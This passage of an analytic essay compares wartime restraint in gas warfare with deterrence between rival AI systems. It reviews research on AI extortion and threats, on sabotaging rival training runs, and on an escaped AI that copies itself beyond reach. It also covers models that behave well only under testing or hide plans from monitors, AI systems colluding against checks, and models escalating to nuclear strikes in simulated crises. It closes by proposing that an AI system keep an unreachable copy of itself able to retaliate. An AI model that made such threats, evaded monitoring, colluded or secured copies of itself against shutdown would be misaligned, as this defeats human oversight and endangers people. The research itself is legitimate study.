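Fear of reprisal correctly predicts the outcome in four of the six cases, usefulness in five, and military culture in all six. The taboo explanation is correct in three of the four cases where it gives a clear prediction. Its prediction for bombing is unclear because people were horrified by bombing but governments had never agreed on a rule about it.

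The fear explanation predicts the opposite of what happened in both bombing cases. Germany seemed stronger in the air and had less to lose, but it did not respond to the British raids of May 1940. Britain believed it was weaker and attacked anyway. Usefulness fails to explain only British bombing, and only if it is measured by the damage the bombers actually did. The RAF estimated that bombing was extremely useful, and by that measure the prediction would be correct. But a theory that relies on what a service believed about its weapons is hardly different from Legro's.

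Culture matches all six rows of the table, but this is limited evidence for Legro's theory, because he developed it with these cases in view and the rows come from only three limits and two countries. The table also covers events only up to the first breach. The Luftwaffe had prepared mainly to support the army, but it went on to bomb British cities for eight months, so its habits did not stop Hitler from using it for another purpose.

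A more basic objection is that military culture may only reflect geography and resources. Germany had powerful armies on its borders and needed an air force that could help its own army. Britain was an island with a small army and had more use for long-range bombers. Germany could not match the Royal Navy's battleships, so it relied on submarines. Britain depended on imports and had good reason to want submarines outlawed. On this view, the cultures Legro describes are sensible responses to each country's position, and an analyst could predict the same behaviour from that position alone.

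To separate the effects of a country's position from those of its services' habits, Legro needs cases in which the two favoured different policies. The best is British bombing before the fall of France. London was large and within reach of German bombers, and the Cabinet thought Germany was stronger in the air, so Britain's position favoured restraint. The air staff had nevertheless suggested attacking the Ruhr while Germany was still fighting in Poland. The case is less useful from June 1940, because Britain then had few other ways to attack Germany. Britain's restraint with submarines is also ambiguous, because the Royal Navy may have disliked attacks on trade or the government may have wanted to keep neutral countries friendly. Geography probably did much to form these habits over the decades, but they could still lead a service to favour a plan that no longer suited the country's position.

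### How the causes work together

The four explanations compete less than the table suggests, because each cause could strengthen the others. Fear of a gas war led armies to keep their gas away from the fighting, as the Japanese did in 1944 and the Germans in 1945. This also made it harder to start one at short notice.

Unreadiness in turn made commanders more reluctant to use gas. Officers who had never trained with it could not promise much from using it, and they had good reason to expect their own troops to suffer in retaliation. They also had other weapons that they understood better. Because they were already reluctant, it did not take much of a threat to deter them.

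The formula given earlier, in which restraint pays when d is at least (T − R)/(T − P), shows how large this effect could be. Suppose the enemy can retaliate only weakly, so that R is 3 and P is 2.5. If an army expects a great deal from a surprise gas attack, and T is 5, d must be at least 0.8. If it expects little, and T is only 3.2, d need only be about 0.29. If the army is also so unprepared for a gas war that P falls to 1.5, the threshold drops to about 0.12. That army would refrain even if it saw only a one-in-eight chance of still being at war next month. These numbers are again invented, but they show how an uncertain threat could restrain an army that had little wish to use gas.

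This may be why the Allied warnings of 1942 and 1943 did not need to be fully convincing. It also helps explain why threats failed to protect cities. The RAF had prepared for bombing more than for anything else and expected a great deal from it, so Germany would have needed a far stronger threat to deter British bombing.

Preparing to retaliate could also weaken restraint. To make its threats believable, the United States built factories, trained troops and expanded the Chemical Warfare Service. This ended the lack of readiness that had helped keep it from using gas. By December 1943 the head of the service was asking to use gas first.

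## The argument for similar restraint between rival AI systems

Fear of reprisal helped keep gas out of the war between Britain and Germany, so it might also restrain capable AI systems whose aims conflict. Such a system might act for a company or government, or pursue its own aims. It could threaten to destroy something a rival values or, if the rival cares about the welfare of other beings, to make those beings suffer. The great danger is that it would carry out the threat.

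### How a threat could end in destruction

Clifton (2020) wrote *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* as a research agenda for the Center on Long-Term Risk, which tries to prevent suffering on an enormous scale. The agenda treats extortion by powerful agents as one way dealings between AI systems could go disastrously wrong. In one of Clifton's examples, both sides get 0 if nobody makes a threat. If the target gives in to a threat, it loses 5 and the threatener gains 5. If the target refuses and the threatener carries out the threat, the target loses 10 and the threatener loses 2.

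Once the target has refused, the threatener does better by backing down, and a target that knows this has no reason to give in. But the threatener can commit itself in advance, for example by handing the decision to a program it cannot stop. With these payoffs, the threatener gains on average from such threats as long as the chance of refusal is below five in seven. It could therefore keep making them even if most targets refused, and every refusal would lead to destruction that neither side wanted.

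Two systems might also commit themselves at the same time. Clifton compares this to Chicken, a game in which two drivers race towards each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver can win by visibly throwing out the steering wheel, unless the other has just done the same. In Clifton's version, a driver who swerves alone loses 1 point, the winner gains 1, and each driver loses 10 in a crash. If each drives on at random one time in ten, neither can do better by changing strategy alone, and they crash in 1 percent of games. Over 69 games, the chance of at least one crash is 50 percent.

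Extortion demands more than most of the wartime threats did. Churchill's warning of May 1942 required Germany only to keep refraining from gas, so Germany gave up little by complying. A target of extortion has to hand something over, so it has more reason to refuse.

### What the argument from precedent assumes

The argument that AI systems would show the same restraint as the wartime powers has four premises:

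- Each system can hurt the other.
- Both prefer mutual restraint to mutual punishment.
- Each can see violations and tell who committed them.
- They expect to go on dealing with each other.

These are roughly the conditions under which restraint is the better strategy in the repeated game described earlier. Researchers on AI conflict have discussed all four, but none appears to have used the wartime gas case. Clifton suggests studying nuclear deterrence, ransomware, hostage-taking and extortion rackets, but is unsure how much we could learn about AI systems even from these. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), a report from the Cooperative AI Foundation, lists thirteen case studies, including military escalation and automated deterrence but not gas warfare.

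Clifton expects the damage from failed bargaining to grow as the actors become more capable, which supports the premise that AI systems could hurt each other. But restraint depends on each side being able to hurt the other, and Clifton leaves open whether one actor will come to dominate. A dominant system would have little reason to fear reprisal from its victims, just as Italy had little reason to fear it from Ethiopia.

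The preference for restraint is R > P in the earlier notation, and Clifton uses the same letters and makes the same assumption. A threatener loses something by carrying out a threat and may face retaliation. Even two systems that wanted the same indivisible prize could do better than fight for it. If they trusted the same simulation of the war, they could give the prize to whichever side won the simulation and avoid the losses of fighting.

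This shows that fighting is wasteful, but not that both sides prefer restraint to fighting. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* defines conflict broadly, as any outcome that could be changed to make at least one party better off without making another worse off. A system that expected to win might prefer war to leaving its rival alone, even if it would prefer a negotiated surrender to either. Britain may have been in a similar position in 1940, when bombing was one of its few ways to attack Germany.

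On the detection of violations, Clifton describes three rules that an AI system could use to decide when to start punishing another:

- It could watch the other's actions and respond to any that depart from what the two have agreed.
- It could respond when its own results fall too far below what cooperation should produce.
- It could train a model to estimate the probability that the other is cooperating, and respond when that probability is low.

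Only the first of these requires the system to observe the other's actions directly. A system that judges by its own results could mistake bad luck for an attack. Clifton calls the grim trigger "an extremely dangerous strategy" for promoting cooperation and suggests training more forgiving ones. The agenda leaves open for research how quickly cooperation would break down as observation got worse.

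AI systems might, however, have a way to check intentions that governments lacked in 1939. In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz studied a game in which each player submits a program that can read the other's code. If both submit a program that cooperates only with an exact copy of itself, cooperation is stable even if they meet just once. The length of the relationship would then matter less. But this works only if the code controls what the system does. Clifton gives the example of two robots that each press a button, but neither can verify that the other's program moves its finger.

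When AI systems meet repeatedly, each can build a reputation for keeping its word. This would make both promises of restraint and extortion threats more believable, since a system could carry out a few threats, even at a loss to itself, to frighten later targets.

Clifton is not confident that AI systems would use peaceful bargaining strategies by default, and does not conclude that fear will prevent conflict. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* warns that handing decisions to AI agents could increase the speed and scale of conflict, although these agents might also mediate disputes or monitor agreements.

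One of Clifton's proposals would make threats less harmful instead of deterring them. An AI system would adopt a surrogate goal, something it does not really value but defends as if it did. In Clifton's example, the threatener loses 1.9 by carrying out a threat against the surrogate, instead of 2, so a rational threatener would target the surrogate. The target's true loss would then be 0 instead of 10. The threatener would have to believe that the system would respond to these threats as it would to threats against things it really values, which Clifton recognises as a serious obstacle.

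### Deterrence between states over AI

States might also try to deter each other from using AI to dominate the world by threatening to sabotage each other's AI projects. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that this kind of deterrence already exists and calls it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. On this account, rivals would sabotage any state's aggressive bid for dominance through AI before it succeeded.

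States would start with espionage and could then secretly corrupt the training of a rival's AI system. If that failed, they could openly attack data centres or nearby power stations, first with cyberattacks and then with missiles. Wider hostilities could follow. Hendrycks and his co-authors think states need no treaty for this deterrence to work, only a shared understanding of their situation, which makes it a form of tacit restraint. They mention chemical weapons as something great powers have kept from terrorists, not as a weapon great powers refrained from using on each other.

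The threat differs from wartime retaliation in its timing. Britain could have retaliated after a gas attack, but a state could not retaliate once its rival had achieved complete dominance. It would have to attack beforehand, based on what it thought the rival was about to achieve. The threshold for attacking would therefore be hard to define, especially since some data centres only run services for consumers, while others may be training a system that could upset the balance of power. Hendrycks and colleagues propose inspections to tell them apart, possibly by AI systems that report whether a project keeps to the rules without revealing its secrets. They also want large data centres built far from cities, unlike London's docks, so that an attack on one would spare civilians.

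A state could also wrongly blame a rival for an ordinary failure in a training run. Hendrycks and colleagues note that training runs are unpredictable even without faults, and count this as useful cover for sabotage. They also say that each side must know the other's readiness to attack, so that nobody misreads an incident. But it would be hard to keep sabotage secret and make its meaning clear at the same time.

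They consider a voluntary halt to dangerous AI development implausible because armed forces want the capabilities it would restrict. Legro's findings give this some support, since limits in the Second World War failed where a military service wanted the forbidden method. The same desire would also make sabotage a weaker deterrent, because a government that expected world dominance from its AI project might accept a high risk of losing the project.

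Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, welcome more study of the proposal but doubt that it would be stable. States would have to be able to see and damage each other's projects. This is probably possible while the most advanced training needs many thousands of specialised chips, but that could change. Security would have to be strong enough to keep out terrorists and criminals, yet weak enough to let in rival governments. Barnett and Scher rate the risk of war under this arrangement as high and the risk of losing control of AI as medium. These ratings are their own judgements, and their employer, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, favours an international halt.

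The strength of the threat needed also depends on how attractive the race for dominance is. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) model the case for racing as a Prisoner's Dilemma. A state gets 4 if it races alone, 3 if neither races, 2 if both race and 0 if only its rival does. In a repeated game these payoffs would require a d of 0.5, the same as in the earlier example. But they reject this model, arguing that racing increases the danger of catastrophe even for the winner, including through preventive war, and that the winner might not be able to dominate the others. If they are right, T may be lower than R, and states would have reason to refrain without any threat. They prefer international cooperation, perhaps with carefully designed deterrence.

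A threat of sabotage gives a rival no assurance about what will happen to it if it holds back. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) focus on that assurance, asking how the United States could convince other countries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival, so that they would not start a war to stop the United States from acquiring such AI. They consider it far from clear that AI could give any country such power, but other governments might fear it anyway. Hull had wanted to offer Japan a similar assurance in 1942.

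Patell and Guest identify two difficulties with such a promise. One is that AI might make a country so powerful that no penalty for breaking its word would matter. The other is that a government's intentions can change, because new people take office or because power changes the people already there. They discuss public commitments, rules for the government's own use of AI, and instructions to AI systems to respect other countries' sovereignty. They also consider measures that would make attacking other countries difficult or impossible, some of which depend on technology that does not yet exist.

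Roosevelt's pledge of June 1943 still constrained Truman two years later, which is encouraging evidence for public commitments, but breaking it would not have given the United States dominance over the world. Patell and Guest themselves doubt that American voters would punish a leader for breaking a promise to an adversary. They think assurances are more likely to work if other countries are unsure whether America will gain overwhelming power or would want to abuse it, because then it might be enough to reduce their fear.

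### How language models behave in crises and repeated games

Experiments with language models can show how current systems respond to threats. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. On each turn, both players chose at the same time. Each announced an intention and then picked one of 30 actions, ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. The action did not have to match the announced intention. Occasionally the program replaced an action with a more aggressive one, and only the player whose action was replaced knew it was an accident.

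The results give little support to the idea that threats produce restraint. Threats led to counter-escalation more often than to compliance, and conflicts escalated faster when both sides' threats were credible. No model ever accommodated its opponent or withdrew, although models sometimes reduced the level of violence. Payne found no sign that a nuclear taboo restrained the models, but full-scale nuclear attacks were rare.

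Deadlines changed the models' behaviour. Claude Sonnet 4 won all its open-ended games against the other models but only 33 percent of those with a deadline. GPT-5.2's win rate rose from zero to 75 percent. It had seemed passive in open-ended games, but when it faced defeat by a deadline it was willing to launch a strategic nuclear attack. This fits the prediction that restraint weakens as the end approaches. But the percentages come from very few games. GPT-5.2's record implies that it played four open-ended games and eight with a deadline.

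The design of the games also made restraint unattractive. Every game had a winner, and 86 percent ended in a knockout. If one side must lose, the two players cannot both prefer mutual restraint to conflict, so the games did not really test the second premise of the argument from precedent. The models played human leaders in a fictional crisis, and their developers have since released newer models.

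A repeated Prisoner's Dilemma is a better test because both players can gain from restraint. Payne summarises such tournaments that he ran with Baptiste Alloui-Cros in 2025, in which language models made nearly 32,000 decisions. Google's Gemini exploited opponents that always cooperated, and it retaliated against those that did not. OpenAI's models stayed cooperative even with hostile opponents, and did very badly against them, while Anthropic's Claude adapted more flexibly. The models' explanations for their choices referred to how long the game might last and what kind of opponent they faced. Gemini's behaviour resembles Japan's contrasting treatment of Chinese and American troops. Models from different developers responded too differently for a single prediction about reciprocity to cover them all.

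Earlier experiments had suggested that language models tend to escalate. In 2024 Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues found this tendency in several models they tested in simplified conflicts. That year Max Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China, and found the models significantly more aggressive. Small changes in how the researchers described the situation also strongly affected the models. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) extends such testing to nuclear proliferation and arms control.

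Systems with the same goal can still fail to cooperate if they have learned different rules. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* describes a test with two copies of GPT-3.5, now a very old model. The researchers trained one on American driving rules, which require drivers to pull over to the right for an ambulance, and the other on Indian rules, which require pulling over to the left. The two models failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for copies without this training. Either rule would have worked if both models had followed it. Rival AI systems would also need to settle on the same limit, and they might not have one as obvious as "no gas".

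## Where the wartime comparison fails for AI systems

The rule "no gas" lasted partly because it was simple. Armies also usually had time to investigate a suspicious incident, and they could be fairly sure that a gas attack had come from a government's own forces. Many officers disliked gas, and some could obstruct an order to use it.

The table lists eight conditions that supported restraint and the likely effect on each of moving from armies to AI systems. There is no record of rival AI systems deterring each other, so most of these judgements rest on argument or conjecture.

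| Condition in the war | Effect of the difference on restraint | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Time to inquire before replying | Either, depending on how fast systems can check reports | Conjecture |
| A visible threshold | Weakens it | Argument |
| Reliable attribution | Weakens it | Argument |
| Populations both sides wanted to protect | Either | Conjecture |
| Services that disliked the weapon | Either | Tests of language models |
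| Officials who could refuse or delay | Weakens it, unless humans keep control | One incident, some tests |
| Rough equality | Either | Argument |
| An expected future | Either | Simulated games, conjecture |

### Speed, thresholds and blame

German investigators had days to study the gas attack at Jasło, but two AI systems might attack each other within seconds. *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (Generous, Cook and Pruet, 2025), a paper from Los Alamos National Laboratory, warns that powerful AI could quickly turn a fairly stable situation into a war, skipping the steps at which governments might have stopped. But a system that can reply in a second may also be able to check a report that quickly, so the danger comes when systems reply faster than they can check.

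AI systems might also deal with each other far more often than armies do, so even very rare errors would add up. Suppose two systems have 10,000 dealings a day, and one in a million looks like an attack when it is not. They would have a false alarm every 100 days on average. The European war had about one every 17 months, counting only the four known incidents that could have set off a gas war.

The threshold for AI systems would probably be closer to the one for bombing than to the one for gas. A system could punish a rival by deleting its data, corrupting its training, slowing a service or walking away from a deal, and some of these are also ordinary competition. Generous and colleagues say it is unclear which AI-related actions states would refuse to tolerate. They ask how serious an attack on a country's AI infrastructure would be, and whether AI scientists would be lawful targets in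 a war. They want governments to agree on the answers beforehand.

A rule against making any being suffer as a punishment would be about as simple as "no gas", but violations could be harder to verify. Doctors could examine gas casualties. If computers can host beings that suffer, which is uncertain, an AI system could break the rule on its own machines, where nobody outside could count the victims or confirm that they existed.

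A gas attack was strong evidence against the commanders of the army that made it, but the name on an AI agent is much weaker evidence of who is responsible. A thief could run a stolen copy, an intruder could take over the original, and an impostor could send messages in its name. Digital signatures might expose the impostor but not the intruder, who would have the genuine key. Inspecting the original's code would not show whether it or a stolen copy had carried out an attack, since both have the same code. Generous and colleagues add that AI could produce weapons that are hard to trace, such as sophisticated cyberattacks and slow-acting germs, or spread disinformation to hide the attacker.

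An attacker who expects to escape blame has little reason to fear reprisal, as when Japan disguised its plague attacks on China. When blame is hard to assign, an innocent system also has less reason to behave well, since it may be punished whatever it does.

### What each side would protect

British planners feared reprisals against their crowded island, and Tōjō feared them against Japan's crowded cities. An AI system that acts for a government might share such fears. One that pursues its own aims may have nothing comparable at risk, especially if it keeps backups of itself. Another system might care so much about the welfare of others that a ruthless rival could easily threaten it. Both sides in the war had a reason to hold back because both had civilians to lose, but here only the caring system would have that reason. Generous and colleagues suggest that states may go to war more readily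 if autonomous systems do most of the fighting and fewer people die.

Developers could train something like the officers' dislike of gas into an AI system. Current models show some reluctance to use nuclear weapons, but it is inconsistent. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* tested eight models as advisers to states in crises, with five responses to choose from. The models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8 to 23 percent of answers, depending on the model. Most of these were threats, and no model chose nuclear use in more than 1.9 percent of its answers.

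When the researchers asked each question five times, the models gave the same answer every time for only 43 percent of the escalation prompts. Seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when they were advising North Korea. An army whose dislike of gas varied this much would have been less reliable in refraining from its use. The test used multiple-choice questions and models that their developers have since replaced, so it is better evidence of how changeable such preferences can be than of what future systems will prefer. Developers could also change a model's preferences by retraining it, probably much faster than an army can change its habits.

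### Subordinates and copies

Hitler needed the cooperation of officers who had more to lose from a gas war than he did. An AI system might instead act through copies of itself, which may have no separate future to protect.

*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) cites reports on the incidents in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Some agents ended their own runs to get information for others. If agents will give up their own runs for the group, they may not be much use as a check on it. These incidents alone cannot show how common this behaviour is, and the agents involved were working towards a shared goal, not objecting to an order.

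The models rarely refused in the tests of nuclear advice either. GLM, the model with the most refusals and failed answers combined, refused only five times in about 47,600 answers. But recommending an option in a test is different from carrying it out. Human officials could still refuse, and seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that humans will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Those statements do not cover the many lesser ways one AI system could punish another.

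### Equality and the future

Restraint between equals is weak evidence of what either will do after pulling ahead. Patell and Guest point out that an aggressive country could pretend to be restrained, wait until AI gave it overwhelming power, and then break its word. An AI system could do the same. A rival that expected this would be tempted to attack early, and Generous and colleagues think a lead of only several months might be enough to tempt it. But if Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum are right to doubt that the winner of an AI race could dominate the others, the losers could still retaliate, and deterrence might survive a large gap in ability.

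How long an AI system expects to keep running could also strengthen or weaken its restraint. A system that might run indefinitely has good reason to be patient. But developers retire models, often on a date they announce in advance. A known date would remove the uncertainty that helped to sustain wartime restraint, unless the system cared about its successors. Payne's simulated crises, in which deadlines sharply changed the models' behaviour, give some reason to take this possibility seriously.

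### An AI system that nobody controls

Deterrence needs an opponent that notices threats, weighs consequences and changes its behaviour to avoid punishment. Each system discussed so far has had something to lose and some way to avoid losing it. Generous and colleagues doubt that this would be true of a powerful AI system outside human control, which they think is unlikely to have the same incentives. They also think that once it could copy itself and secure its own computing power, sanctions, legal penalties and even physical force might have little effect.

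Part of this argument is weak, because a system described as highly capable and concerned with its own survival could presumably recognise and weigh threats to that survival. The point about copies is stronger, because humans cannot credibly threaten to destroy a system if they cannot find every copy.

Humans would also find it hard to promise to spare the system if it complied, because they would probably want to shut down an escaped system however well it behaved. Roosevelt's 1942 warning to Japan lacked such a promise too. If the system expected to be shut down anyway, it would gain nothing by holding back, and a bigger threat would not change that. Humans could promise to let it run, but keeping that promise would leave a system running outside their control.

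Generous and colleagues therefore recommend preparation rather than threats. They want close monitoring, dedicated response teams, and an end to training AI systems on the methods people use to detect malicious behaviour. Their argument concerns a system that does not yet exist, and it does not rule out deterrence between two AI systems that could find and damage each other's copies.

### Programs that read each other

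AI systems might make up for some of these losses with methods that no wartime government had. One is to read the other side's code and make restraint depend on it, as in the game Tennenholtz studied, where each player submits a program. Two programs form a program equilibrium if neither player could gain by submitting a different program while the other player's program stayed the same.

With the earlier payoffs, suppose that both players submit Tennenholtz's program:

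*If the other program is identical to this one, refrain. Otherwise, attack.*

The programs match, so both refrain and each player gets 3. If one player switches to a program that always attacks, the programs no longer match, so the other program attacks too. The player who switched then gets 1 instead of the 5 it would get for attacking alone, so it does worse by switching.

The program is fragile, however, because a single extra space in one copy would start a fight. A sturdier program attacks unless it can prove that the other will refrain. In 2022 Andrew Critch and colleagues showed that two such programs do refrain if they can search for long enough proofs, even though each one's decision depends on the other's.

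*Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) describes a simpler method, in which a program refrains outright with a small probability and otherwise simulates its opponent and copies what it does. If the opponent works the same way, the simulated opponent runs a simulation of its own, and so on, until one program refrains outright and the others copy it. If that probability is 5 percent, the chain is 20 programs long on average. With three players, each program may have to simulate two others, and the number of simulations can grow without limit.

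Duclaux and colleagues also showed that when a trusting program meets a suspicious one, the trusting program always refrains and is always attacked, however long the two search for proofs. The suspicious program attacks unless it can prove that the other will refrain, while the trusting one refrains unless it can prove that the other will attack. The German investigators at Jasło gave Poland the benefit of the doubt and lost nothing by it, but a program known to do this invites exploitation.

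These results depend on each player seeing what the other's program will do. Duclaux and colleagues prove that if both players can change their programs' behaviour without the other noticing, the only stable outcomes are those of the ordinary game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, that means both attack. Testing a system without reading its code has the same weakness, because a system that recognises the test can behave well during it and differently afterwards. In Duclaux and colleagues' experiments with small programs, more transparency led to more cooperation, but modern AI models are much harder to read because their behaviour comes from billions of numbers rather than a few lines of instructions.

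Reading a model's reasoning may be easier than reading its code. In Payne's games, the models wrote private assessments before each move. One model wrote that its rival "may interpret our signal as weakness, which we can exploit". That note would have warned a rival with access to it. But a model that had evidence its rival was reading its notes might write something more reassuring, or plan to exploit the rival without writing the plan down.

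Inspection could also correct a mistake that encourages restraint. Ambros's false belief that the Allies had nerve agents may have helped to restrain Germany, and an inspector would have corrected it. Cooperation between AI systems is also not always good for people. Duclaux and colleagues worry mainly that AI systems that should check each other will collude instead, and they think designers may need to limit transparency.

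Better commitment would also make threats more believable. A system that can prove "I will refrain if you do" may also be able to prove "I will punish you unless you pay". DiGiovanni, in *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, imagines two AI systems that each bind a successor to demand 60 percent of a disputed resource. If verifying the other's commitment takes time, both may commit before either finds out, and their demands then total 120 percent. Much of the research has concentrated on which pairs of programs are stable, but *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) points out that players may fail to settle on any of them.

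### Giving threats a harmless target

Even if inspection and commitment fail to prevent threats, the surrogate goals in Clifton's agenda might make them harmless. Caspar Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work in 2016, according to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, and Tobias Baumann published the first account of it in 2017.

Baumann's *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* gives the example of Alice, who could face death threats from Bob. She makes herself care intensely about preventing the existence of a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 cm across. Bob can now demand money by threatening to make the sphere. She may still pay, so this does not stop extortion, but if she refuses and Bob carries out the threat, he makes a sphere and nobody dies.

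*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models could behave like Alice. The researchers wrote 101 scenarios. In a typical one, a rival threatens to spend $100 on advertisements attacking the user's business unless the user leaves a market. In the harmless version, the rival threatens to burn $100 instead, which would cost it just as much. The researchers wanted the model to give in to both threats equally often.

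Simply telling the model to do this worked poorly. Two other methods worked much better. One was to train the model on suitable examples. The other had three steps:

1. The model decides whether the scenario contains a threat to burn money.
2. If it does, the model rewrites it as the ordinary threat.
3. In a fresh conversation, with no mention of surrogate goals, the model responds to the rewritten threat.

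The three-step method also had the fewest side effects. In scenarios where money might burn but nobody made a threat, it changed the models' behaviour by at most about 5 percent, compared with about 9 percent for the trained models. The study used GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, which are all now old. The results are evidence that a target can learn to take a harmless threat seriously, but no threatener had to choose what to threaten, so the study did not test whether threateners would switch to the harmless threat.

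That depends on whether threateners believe in the surrogate goal. In *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals*, Baumann explains why they might not. People usually learn what others value by watching what they do, but an agent with a good surrogate goal does nothing to pursue it until someone makes a threat. The agent could devote some resources to the goal to prove that it cares, but that would leave fewer for its real aims. A threatener might also know that the original target is easier to attack. The agent could make the surrogate more tempting, but threateners would then gain more from extortion.

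DiGiovanni also warns that agents may make larger demands if they expect conflict to do little real damage. Other agents would then have reason to refuse the arrangement unless they could verify that it did not make anyone bargain harder.

### Two false reports

In an invented case, two rival AI systems, A and B, could each destroy the other's archive. Neither has touched the other's archive, and each has promised to retaliate in kind. An outsider then sends each system a forged report that the other has begun deleting its files.

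In the first version, neither system can retaliate until a human official approves, which takes twelve hours. Staff on each side search their own archive for missing files. If each team has a 90 percent chance of exposing the forgery, and the two work independently, there is an 81 percent chance that both sides hold back and a 19 percent chance that at least one attacks. Even then, the victim's staff could ask what had happened, and the attacker could admit its mistake, as the Allies prepared to do after the gas disaster at Bari.

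In the second version, both systems retaliate within a second, without checking, so both archives are now losing files. When A finally looks at its archive, it finds real damage, which seems to confirm the forged report, and B finds the same. The timing is the best sign of the error, since each attack began only after the forged reports arrived. To establish this, A and B would have to compare records, and each would have to trust a record kept by a system that had just attacked it.

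An automatic check could also prevent this, without a human delay. If A had to examine its own archive before replying and could do so in half a second, the forgery would fail almost at once. Human officials would still be useful if the same forged data could fool every automatic check, provided they had another source of information.

Waiting has a cost when the report is true. Suppose that a needless exchange costs A 10, that an inquiry has a 90 percent chance of preventing one, and that waiting during a real attack costs A an extra 4. If q is the chance that the report is true, A should wait when

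9(1 − q) > 4q,

which means whenever q is below about 69 percent. But if a real attack could destroy A's ability to retaliate, waiting might cost 90 instead of 4. A should then wait only if q is below about 9 percent. These figures assume that B is not about to attack because of its own forged report. If it is, A's patience will not save the archives.

Britain could wait for evidence of a gas attack because one raid would not have destroyed all its gas bombs and aircraft. An AI system could get some of the same protection by keeping a copy of itself, with the means to retaliate, where its rival could not reach it.
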